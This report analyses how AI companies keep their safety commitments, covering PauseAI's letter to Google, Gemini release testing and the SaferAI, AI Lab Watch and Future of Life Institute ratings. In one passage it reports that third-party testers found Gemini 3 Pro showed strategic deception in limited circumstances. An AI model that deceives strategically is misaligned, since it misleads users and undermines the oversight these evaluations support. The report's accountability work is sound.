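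This distinction is sensible because commitment I is about assessing risks, not publishing the results, and Google said it had run its own tests before the release. The accusation under commitment VIII is harder to answer, because that commitment calls for companies to explain how governments are involved, and Google refused to say whether they were. Google's best defence would have been that the commitment sets no deadline and does not clearly require a separate explanation for each model.

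The letter was less careful, accusing Google of a general "failure to honour" the commitments and a "troubling breach of trust". It was better justified in rejecting the word "experimental" as an excuse, since a model that anyone on the internet can use has been deployed in any ordinary sense. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory, compared the practice to a car manufacturer asking the public for feedback when the brakes fail.

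### Google's answer

In reply to the letter, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its public promises, including those it made at Seoul. The spokesperson added that Google's models undergo rigorous safety checks during development, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google sent Fortune a similar statement and said it stood by its testing and reporting, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Google had earlier told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

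Google also gave TIME some details it had not given reporters in April. It had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute and a group of outside experts that included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the institute got the model only after its release on 25 March. Anyone who read only the general statement would probably have assumed that the institute had checked the model during development.

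This disclosure is the best evidence that the campaign achieved something. Google had left the question about the British institute unanswered since April, and answered it only when a reporter called about a letter from 60 parliamentarians. Google did not address the requests for a definition of deployment or a timeline in either of its statements.

### Was the letter too harsh or too mild?

People who wanted AI companies to be more careful disagreed about the letter. One critic pointed out in an online discussion that the Seoul commitments do not require a company to report a model's capabilities on the day it releases the model. The critic also thought that most of the danger comes from how companies use models internally, so the public release is a bad moment to focus on. A release-day deadline could backfire if staff rushed the tests to meet it. The critic preferred a deadline one month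 after release, which Google's detailed results would have missed by only a few days.

Defenders of the letter replied that a promise to report implies reporting in time to be useful, and that if Google had wanted two months to do so, it could have asked for them when it signed.

They also argued that the letter had understated the problem. Late testing is more serious than a late report, which may just be late paperwork, because it means that the public used the model before the government's experts had checked it for dangers. Finding dangers before release is a large part of the UK AI Security Institute's purpose. This complaint is stronger than any in the letter, but PauseAI could not have included it because Google revealed when the testing took place only in its reply.

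It is still not a clear breach. Under Commitment I, companies should consider results from outside testers and their home governments "as appropriate", which leaves the choice mostly to the company. Google's home government is also American. Some defenders guessed that no outside group had tested the model before release. That may be right, but Google did not say when Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis got access. The critic eventually agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied, but did not care much about these particular commitments.

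### Gemini 3 arrives with its reports

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, less than three months after the letter, and this time published safety results with the model. Google DeepMind summarised them in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and gave the details in its much longer *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

The longer report describes outside tests in every risk area, while the first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had contained nothing comparable. In one, testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful answers. Others found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding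 its actions or understanding its own situation.

The outside evaluators tested an earlier, similar version of the model, which suggests they did at least some of the work before the release. But the report does not date the tests and identifies the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell who found the deception or whether one group ran several of the tests.

Google did name some testers elsewhere. At the launch it mentioned Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode (SiliconANGLE, 2025), the same three groups it had named to TIME in August. It named them again on 11 December in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). That post announced joint research with the institute and stated that the two had worked together since November 2023 to test Google's most capable models, but it gave no dates for the testing of any particular model.

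Another developer's disclosure shows that the letter's third request was practical. An entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers, including the British and American government institutes, and what most of them tested. The longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks. This disclosure falls slightly short of the exact timeline PauseAI wanted, but Google's report included far less.

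### The dispute over Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, an optional mode of Gemini 3 for especially hard problems. Subscribers to its AI Ultra plan could use the update in the Gemini app, and researchers and companies could apply for access through Google's developer interface, according to IT Brief UK. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

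Google's policy commits it to reassess a model if an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for the updated Deep Think. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

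The inference is plausible, but the two test scores are weaker evidence than they look. The 31.1% was the score of the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, not of Deep Think before the update, so some of the increase may have come from the mode itself. Google had reported in November that Deep Think's safety results were consistent with the ordinary model's, but that finding covered the older version and cannot show that the February update was safe.

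Google's second answer matters more than its first because the policy requires Google to run new evaluations, not to publish them immediately. Google may therefore have kept its promise if it did run them before the update, but outsiders had only the spokesperson's statement that it had. Nobody disputed that subscribers had access, so the letter's definition of deployment would not have settled the argument either. The dispute was about whether an updated mode of an old model counts as a new model, which the letter did not address.

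### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google initially gave the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts, because hackers might misuse it, and voluntarily gave the US government early access.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's safety work on 13 October. The 13-day gap is less troubling than the one in 2025, because a model that only vetted experts can use is not yet deployed by the letter's definition. Argon's first release actually was limited, as in the process Doshi described in April 2025, in which a safety report follows a limited release for feedback.

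Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long, gives the details of Google's tests. It has an overall section on independent external testing and separate ones for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

### Which requests Google met

Google came closest to meeting the second request. It published safety reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro when it released the models, but does not seem to have published the timeline for future models that the lawmakers requested.

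Google partly met the letter's third request. It now names some of its outside testers, but the Gemini 3 Pro report did not link them to their findings or give dates for their work. Google DeepMind's page on frontier safety promises to involve external parties only "where required or appropriate". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version of the policy, found that the policy still relied on Google's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

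There is little sign that Google met the first request. The Gemini 3 Pro report promises tests for a new model's "first external deployment" but does not specify whether an experimental release counts.

No source credits the campaign with any of the later changes, and Isaac and Larter do not mention the letter. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply four weeks before PauseAI published the letter, and California's governor signed SB 53 a month after. SB 53 was in force when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, so Google had a legal reason to publish safety reports on them. The voluntary process that the American government set up earlier in 2026 to vet the most powerful models is also a more likely explanation for its early access to Argon than a letter from British politicians.

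The letter could have had more influence on Gemini 3 Pro, which came out before SB 53 took effect. But reporters had been criticising Google since April, and the company may simply have returned to its usual practice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, four weeks before the letter.

Miller also called for "real regulation", telling TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working". The British government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI in February 2025, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. A year later, more than 300 people joined a march in London that PauseAI UK helped to organise, according to PauseAI (2026). The marchers' demand was for the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, rather than for safety reports.

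## SaferAI's ratings of published safety policies

SaferAI, a French non-profit founded by Siméon Campos, reads companies' risk evaluation policies and rates each one as a percentage. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* gives SaferAI's stated purpose as improving how companies manage risk and making them more accountable. SaferAI deducts marks for wording such as Google DeepMind's promise to involve outsiders only "where required or appropriate".

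SaferAI's 65 criteria come from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, which have had decades to learn from accidents. Stelling and colleagues published the method and the results for twelve companies in December 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. They chose a standard that no AI company could be expected to meet yet, because regulators and investors may want the same assurance from an AI developer as from an airline.

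### How a sentence becomes a percentage

The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 10% if it barely mentions it. The other possible marks are 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%, and wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

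One criterion is whether the company has stated, at least in words, the most risk it would accept in each area of danger. Google DeepMind got 10% because it linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. xAI got 50% for its August 2025 policy, which set a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons or cyberattacks but had no equivalent for loss of control. Meta got 75% for listing the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams.

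SaferAI also asks for probabilities in two related criteria. Its example of a complete answer is a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. xAI gave no comparable probability, which lowered its score at the first step of the calculation.

| Step | xAI's marks and their weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the acceptable risk | 50% in words, 0% partly in numbers, 0% fully in numbers (equal weights) | 17% |
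| Setting the acceptable risk | 17% for stating it (80%), 0% for how xAI chose it (20%) | 13% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 13% for the acceptable risk (35%), 25% for turning it into thresholds (65%) | 21% |
| Whole policy | 22%, 21%, 5% and 16% for the four groups (equal weights) | 16% |

The criterion on stating the acceptable risk in words makes up about 2.3% of the total rating. If xAI had matched Meta's score of 75% on it, xAI's rating would have risen by only about 0.6 points. A company would have to rewrite much of its policy to change its rating noticeably.

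### The results for twelve companies

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
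| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The median is 18%. On some criteria, nearly every company fails:

- No company scored above 10% for a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet.
- No company scored above 10% for putting a number on how well its safeguards against misuse must work, such as a success rate below 1% for people trying to trick the model.
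- All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

Internal oversight is also weak. Only Anthropic describes in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and only G42 has a dedicated risk committee of managers.

Some of these shortcomings would not be hard to fix. OpenAI's first policy, from December 2023, set up a team to look for new kinds of risk and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The current version contains no such commitment. Other shortcomings may be impossible to fix for now. Nobody can reliably calculate the yearly probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, so a company that published a figure might be making it up.

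To separate these cases, Stelling and colleagues took the best mark any company had earned on each criterion and calculated what a policy combining them would score. The marks on individual criteria give 54%, three times the median. The paper's discussion gives 51%, apparently because it uses the best single company's score for risk analysis rather than the best mark on each criterion.

The composite would score 75% on governance and 39% on risk analysis. Companies could therefore improve their governance by copying each other, and many of the practices have long existed in banking. Risk analysis may need methods that don't exist yet.

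On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Naver, for example, promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and Nvidia promises regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these companies, but also that companies can make ambitious promises more easily when they don't expect to need them soon.

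### The ratings of 2024 and 2025

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, just after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. Campos told TIME, in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, that the ratings would "fill a hole" until governments did their own assessments. SaferAI scored six companies out of five. Anthropic scored highest and xAI scored zero. SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak".

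The second edition, in July 2025, was the first to use the 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). No company was rated above "weak". Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores had fallen since October, and OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind to come second.

Campos said that Google had done some good safety research but made few firm commitments in its policies. Anthropic had changed its policy in May 2025, which probably explains part of its fall. In a later paper, SaferAI criticized unexplained changes made close to important releases, citing an article that accused Anthropic of quietly backing away from its commitments.

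A change in method may explain part of both falls. The 2024 ratings covered everything a company had published, including safety reports and research papers, whereas the 2025 ratings covered only the policy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish a lot of safety research, so the change could lower their ratings more than most companies'. SaferAI made the change because it thought the old approach favoured large companies that publish more, and because a research paper may describe something a company did once and never repeated. These are good reasons to prefer the newer ratings, but the change makes the older ones a poor baseline for comparison.

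### Seven broad questions instead of 65 narrow ones

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a different design for GovAI. Graders would give a policy seven separate grades from A to F:

- **Credibility:** would the policy keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?
- **Robustness:** does it allow for uncertainty?
- **Feasibility:** how hard are the commitments to meet?
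- **Compliance:** how likely is the company to meet them?
- **Empowerment:** do the staff responsible have the power to carry it out?
- **Transparency:** can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them?
- **External scrutiny:** do third parties examine the policy?

Three indicators under each criterion help graders choose a grade. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means that almost every part needs work. The proposal includes a table of grades for five imaginary policies but no grades for real ones.

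GovAI's rubric differs most from SaferAI's method in its questions about feasibility and compliance. SaferAI takes a promise at face value, so a company that promises more than it can deliver gets a better rating. Under GovAI's rubric, the same promise could lower the company's grade for compliance.

Current good practice also may not be enough to meet GovAI's credibility criterion. Alaga and colleagues say the ideal policy might be to train no frontier models until someone can formally prove them safe. SaferAI's composite of the best existing wording could therefore still get a poor grade for credibility.

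But broad questions are harder to answer consistently. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders would have to make many judgement calls and that a company might not know from its grade what to change. SaferAI tries to solve the second problem by giving a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 marks.

### AI Lab Watch and why it ended

Zach Stein-Perlman, who later drew attention to xAI's breach, wanted to grade companies' actions as well as their written policies. He listed actions that would make AI safer and scored companies on whether they had taken them. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me".

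In 2025 he rebuilt the scorecard from scratch and added a companion site on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. He introduced the site in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* and thought the site was more or less the only analysis of those tests.

Stein-Perlman (2025) gave even lower scores than SaferAI in some areas. Google DeepMind got 26% for planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard. Anthropic got 14%, Microsoft got 1%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek got 0%. No company scored above 5% for preparing to protect its models from the most capable state hackers.

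Readers questioned the precision of these numbers. In the discussion of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one asked Stein-Perlman why the site had so many numbers if he was not happy with them. He replied that they were "much better than nothing" and that a more cautious format would have left out real information.

In September 2025 Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site. He gave no reason in the notice he posted there, saying only that he might return or hand the site over to someone else. By the end of the year he was writing about the tax treatment of donations, and he described himself on his forum profile as researching donation opportunities. His later profile lists his work as research on priorities for philanthropy. He seems to have stopped because he moved to other work, not because he had decided scorecards were useless.

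A scorecard that depends on one unpaid person can easily end this way. Stein-Perlman saw the problem at the start, and wrote in the comments on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that a version designed to attract attention would need a credible organisation behind it, scoring by recognised experts, and criteria less focused on extinction. He expected someone else to produce one soon.

### How much the percentages depend on the graders

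For SaferAI's ratings, one researcher gave the first marks in three of the groups and another gave them for governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks for consistency. Nobody independently scored the policies a second time, so there is no rate of agreement like the one Wang and colleagues reported. SaferAI defends its approach by saying that it published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, which readers can use to challenge any mark.

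A comparison with METR suggests that evaluators will probably disagree about some policies. SaferAI gave xAI 50% for its commitment to halt development, and no company scored higher, though SaferAI noted that xAI only said it "may" shut a system down. METR had listed xAI among the companies with no conditions for halting development.

The figures in SaferAI's paper also vary slightly, with Meta's risk analysis score listed as 27% in the main results and 30% in the appendix. Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind therefore means very little, but such discrepancies are far too small to explain the gap between Anthropic and Cohere.

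GovAI's rubric has a better procedure for handling disagreement. Alaga and colleagues suggest that experts grade a policy separately, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then grade it again. This would separate real disagreements from misunderstandings.

### What the weights reward

SaferAI chose the weights according to its own view of what matters, and the order at the top depends on them. If governance did not count, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about three points, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth.

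G42's position is also awkward because SaferAI helped write its policy. SaferAI discloses this, and there is no sign that it marked G42 generously. But people who help draft a policy will include what they think a good policy needs, and SaferAI's criteria reward the same things. G42 got 90% each for its risk committee, its commitment to outside audits, and its description of how secure its models must be.

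SaferAI gives surprisingly little weight to pausing. A company can earn up to 5 percentage points of its total score by explaining why its policy leaves out certain risks, but only 3.25 by promising to halt development when its safeguards are inadequate. Many campaigners would give the promise to halt more weight than the explanation.

SaferAI rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still had a pause commitment, and gave that commitment 50%. Removing that credit would lower Anthropic's score by about 1.6 points. If nothing else in the policy had changed, this would put Anthropic just behind OpenAI but still far ahead of every other company.

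### Is it fair to penalise flexibility?

SaferAI marks a company down for writing "may", whether the company wants a way out or honestly does not know what the right safeguard will be. Google DeepMind stated that its thresholds for misaligned models were exploratory and that it had not decided how much of this risk to accept. It got 10% for stating acceptable risk, the same as Nvidia, Naver and Cohere. SaferAI does give some credit for candour elsewhere in its ratings. Cohere got 10% for explaining why it ignores the risk of AI acting autonomously, while companies that gave no reasons for their omissions got nothing.

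SaferAI also objects to policies that measure a model's risk against competitors' models. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon indicate that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. GovAI accepts that comparing a model's risk with some baseline is often appropriate, because it shows how much danger the model adds. SaferAI worries that when one company lowers its standards, the baseline falls for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum has replied that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

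Stelling and colleagues concede that flexibility makes sense if a policy is mainly a tool for a company to learn how to manage risk, but they object to it when people rely on the policy to hold the company to account. SB 53 supports their view because it penalises a developer for breaking its own policy, and it's hard for a developer to break a policy in which it wrote only that it "may consider" a measure.

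This also gives companies a reason to be vaguer. A precise commitment earns a better rating from SaferAI but could now lead to a fine, while a bad rating carries no direct penalty. xAI's removal of its numerical limits in June 2026 is at least consistent with this incentive.

### Good documents and good conduct

SaferAI's ratings and Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch both covered openness about risk. SaferAI asked whether a company's policy promised to keep the public informed about risks, while Stein-Perlman asked whether the company shared information about incidents, risks and capabilities.

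| Company | Promise to inform the public (SaferAI) | Sharing risk information (AI Lab Watch, July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 32% |
| xAI | 75% | 28% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 0% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 13% |

The columns measure slightly different things, and Stein-Perlman graded more harshly, so the size of the gaps is not very informative. But Microsoft's promises were rated among the best, and it got the worst possible score for sharing. SaferAI's method could not have detected that difference.

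Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that write good policies and then ignore them, and underrate companies that do more than they disclose. They also check only whether a policy includes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could score well for precise thresholds even if it had set them far too high.

Their example of poor follow-through is the missing safety report on Grok 4, though Grok Code Fast 1 would have been a clearer one. Alaga and colleagues suggest audits by people with access to confidential documents and key staff. These would address the problem more directly than any reading of published policies, but companies would have to agree to them.

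### What companies changed after the ratings

Two companies revised their policies soon after the July 2025 ratings, and both lost marks on several criteria. xAI's final policy in August dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and softened other wording. Its rating fell from 18% to 16%.

Google DeepMind published its revision, "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework", in September. The company had previously promised that its written argument for a model's safety "will be updated" as new evidence came in, but the revision says it "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind also removed the names of the councils that oversee the policy, as well as a figure for how much AI would have to speed up AI research to cross a threshold. Its overall rating stayed at 20%, perhaps because it gained marks elsewhere. Its policy is the only one that covers all four dangers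 SaferAI looks for, including harmful manipulation.

Neither revision fits the view that low ratings push companies to improve. Stelling and colleagues cite four works for the idea that companies respond to public evaluation. Three are about corporate reputation in general, and the fourth, evidently cited by mistake, is a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian school pupils. No company is known to have changed its policy because of a SaferAI rating.

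SaferAI's clearest influence on a company's policy came through its work with G42, which published its policy in February 2025, five months before SaferAI first rated companies on the 65 criteria. As METR did with Magic, SaferAI privately advised a company that wanted a policy. The Future of Life Institute has reused SaferAI's criteria in its own scorecard.

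## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The index applies SaferAI's criteria to companies' risk evaluation policies, and also grades how companies test their models, treat employees who raise concerns, and plan to control AI that outperforms people.

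The institute has published four editions of the index since December 2024. It surveys companies and gives each one specific advice, so readers can check what the companies disclosed when asked and whether they later followed the advice.

### From evidence sheets to a letter grade

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies. The institute chose them mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Until 3 June, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators from safety reports, research papers, benchmark results and news articles. They also emailed each company a survey of 34 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing.

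The staff arranged the evidence in sheets for six domains, and seven outside reviewers gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. The sheets describe roughly what each letter should mean, but no indicator has a fixed weight. One reviewer could base a governance grade mostly on a company's legal structure, and another could base it on how the company treats whistleblowers. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. Anthropic's grades show how this works:

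| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Anthropic's grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The risk evaluation policy | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI | D+ | 1.3 |
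| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | Voluntary commitments, incident reports, stance on regulation | B+ | 3.3 |
| Average | | | | 2.55 |

The institute published 2.66, not 2.55. It seems to average the exact scores and convert them to letters separately, always rounding down. In the summer 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, which prints both numbers and letters for each domain, Anthropic's exact scores average 2.64, the published figure, while its letters average 2.57. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 2.65 for its risk evaluation policy and got a C+, worth 2.3, although 2.65 is much closer to the 2.7 of a B-. Rounding down by an average of 0.11 points per domain would explain the gap in 2026.

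The same rule gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 a C, since a C+ starts at 2.3, although the institute calls it a C+ elsewhere in the report. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one had raised OpenAI's grade there by a full letter, its overall score would have risen by about 0.02, which could have been enough for a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

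The index gives companies little reason to publish a risk evaluation policy. xAI, which has one, got a D for safety frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none and got a D-, because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams. Judging by the letter grades, that difference is worth 0.05 points in the overall score. Reviewers also condemned Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment, but its grade for safety frameworks still rose from C+ to B-.

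### The grades in four editions

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

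Anthropic has ranked first in every edition of the index, but its score has barely changed since July 2025, going from 2.64 to 2.67 to 2.66. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores rose during 2025 and then fell slightly.

The institute changed the index between editions, though less than Stanford changed its own. The index had 33 indicators in July 2025, 35 in December and 37 in 2026. In December the institute replaced two one-off tests of how well models resist attacks with repeatable benchmarks. It also added indicators on three voluntary commitments, including the ones from Seoul. The two new indicators in 2026 cover serious safety incidents and military use. The panel grew from six reviewers to eight, then shrank to seven.

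DeepSeek's grades suggest the scores at the lower end of the table are fairly unstable. The company had no risk evaluation policy and ignored the survey in all three editions, but its score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47. The rise may have come partly from a change in method. The institute had admitted that its approach was "rather Western-centric", and in December 2025 it began giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. It kept the summary in 2026, so the summary can't explain the fall.

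xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 looks more like a real decline, since it lost ground in four of the six domains. It can't reflect xAI's removal of the numerical limits from its policy, because that version took effect on 30 June, almost four weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

### What companies disclosed in the survey

Answering the survey is voluntary, and companies may skip questions. The institute publishes the answers in full, as Stanford did with companies' reports.

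OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI were the only three of the seven companies to answer in summer 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them that winter, bringing the total to five of eight. In 2026 Meta answered for the first time and xAI stopped answering, so the total stayed at five, out of nine. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have never answered, and Mistral did not answer in its first year in the index.

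Google DeepMind's 2026 answers gave the clearest example of new information. The company disclosed that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, and that its safety report had not mentioned them. It also said it considered Gemini 3 Pro its most recent new flagship under its risk evaluation policy. This helps to explain its behaviour in the dispute over Deep Think, because it apparently regarded even Gemini 3.1 Pro as an update to a model it had already assessed.

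Google DeepMind also said that it pays its outside testers, though never on condition of a particular result, and that it has the final say over what its safety reports include about their findings. The British lawmakers had not asked in their letter who paid the testers or who edited the results, both of which matter for judging the tests' independence.

OpenAI admitted that outside testers had finished their work only after the model was in broad use within the company. It also admitted that it had no written rule requiring it to notify anyone outside the company if tests showed that a model was too dangerous to deploy, even if it never released the model. Based on these admissions, the institute recommended assessing the risks of internal use before it becomes widespread and promising to tell the authorities when a model crosses a threshold.

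Z.ai also gained little from being open. In December 2025, reviewers praised it as the only company that let outside testers publish their results without censorship. In 2026 it answered that it had not commissioned any independent tests before release, and its grade for risk assessment fell from D+ to F. The grade may well be fair, but a company with a similarly bad answer could decide to skip the question.

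xAI had answered every survey since the first edition. The Future of Life Institute gives no reason for its withdrawal, and had to reuse xAI's answers from 2025 to assess its whistleblowing policy. Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so silence could lower a company's grade directly. But the effect should be small. If the ten indicators had equal weight, moving from no credit to full credit for answering would add about 0.07 points to the overall score. That happens to be just enough to lift xAI from an F to a D-, but it would not undo most of the fall.

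### Which advice companies followed

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed ways for each company to improve with "relatively modest effort". Its findings a year later show what happened to most of that advice:

| Company | Advice in July 2025 | Situation in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Published one on breaches of its risk evaluation policy, but keeps a broader one internal |
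| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Publish a full whistleblowing policy | None has |
| Google DeepMind | Invest more in outside testing | Commissioned tests in four areas of risk, but has no formal audit |
| Google DeepMind | Coordinate its safety team with Google's policy team | Reviewers still saw a gap between its chief executive's words and Google's lobbying |
| OpenAI | Rebuild its safety teams | Listed its teams, but not how many people work in them |
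| xAI | Strengthen its draft risk evaluation policy | Finished it, but reviewers considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding" |
| Meta, xAI | Test for severe risks and publish the results | Both did more, but reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests |
| Z.ai | Publish the risk evaluation policy it promised at Seoul | Has not |
| DeepSeek | Publish a risk evaluation policy | Has not |
| All | Publish a concrete plan for controlling AI as capable as people | Reviewers found no credible one |

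Companies mostly followed the advice that matched a legal duty under the European Union's rules or, later, SB 53. Z.ai and DeepSeek received the simplest recommendation, to publish a policy of any kind, but neither company followed it.

Praise didn't seem to influence companies much either. In July 2025, reviewers commended Anthropic for running the only trial with human participants to test whether its model helped people with biological weapons, like the hypothetical test at Larch. No company ran such a trial for the models covered in either of the Index's next two editions. The July reviewers also praised Anthropic as the only company that did not train its models on users' conversations by default. Anthropic changed that policy in August 2025.

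In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute urged Meta to complete the survey and sign the European Union's Code of Practice. Meta completed the survey for the next edition but has still declined to sign the code.

### The campaign for published whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy tells employees how to report wrongdoing, who will investigate and how the company will protect them from retaliation. It is relevant to risk evaluation policies because outsiders can seldom see whether a company follows its own rules, and an employee would probably be the first to know if it skipped a test or hid a bad result.

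The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people at AI companies who want to report risks, has campaigned for companies to publish these policies. It also helped the institute study their quality, so the campaign and the index had the same aim and were partly based on the same research.

In July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies in the index that had published its full policy. A year later, two of the nine companies in the index, OpenAI and Anthropic, had done so. OpenAI's publication was not a result of the index. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company published its policy only after journalists revealed that it contained very restrictive clauses against criticising the company.

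Anthropic is the better example of the campaigners' possible influence. In July 2025, the institute asked it to match OpenAI. By December, Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish a version soon, which it later did. Legal requirements don't fully explain the publication. SB 53 forbids retaliation and requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, with monthly updates on the investigation, but the institute's summary of the law mentions no duty to publish the policy. The European Union's Code of Practice lists publication only as an example of good practice.

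The timing suggests the pressure had some effect, though Anthropic may have been planning to publish anyway. The index and the initiative's campaign overlapped, so there is no good way to separate their effects. OpenAI's example may also have helped, since Anthropic would not have wanted to look more secretive than its main rival. The same pressure did not work on Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

To judge quality, the institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, drawn mostly from international standards:

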